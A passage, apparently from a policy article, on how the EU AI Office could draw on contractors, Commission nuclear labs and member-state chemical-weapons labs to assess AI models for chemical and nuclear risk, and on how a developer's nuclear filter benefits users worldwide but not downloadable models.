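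The EU has taken some steps to get expertise. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with one of six parts covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A contractor can bring in good chemists and biologists and perhaps some former weapons scientists, but hiring one doesn't give the office a right to see classified records. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to a dangerous model.

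The AI Office could use expertise within the EU to build a respectable test of chemical knowledge and a partial one of nuclear knowledge. The Commission's research service has nuclear laboratories, and its scientists in Karlsruhe have analysed smuggled nuclear material since the 1990s. They know how to trace and identify material, though not how to design a warhead. Sweden also worked on a nuclear bomb until around 1970. Laboratories in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden help the international chemical weapons watchdog analyse samples, so the EU may be nearly as well placed as Britain on chemical weapons.

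Countries without their own nuclear experts still get some benefit from American work. If Anthropic applies the filter it built with NNSA to conversations worldwide, a user in Tokyo will meet the same restriction as one in Chicago, without Japan needing to see the list behind it. The benefit doesn't extend to models that anyone can download. A government can test such a model without the developer's permission, but only a country with weapons knowledge can tell how dangerous the model's nuclear answers are.
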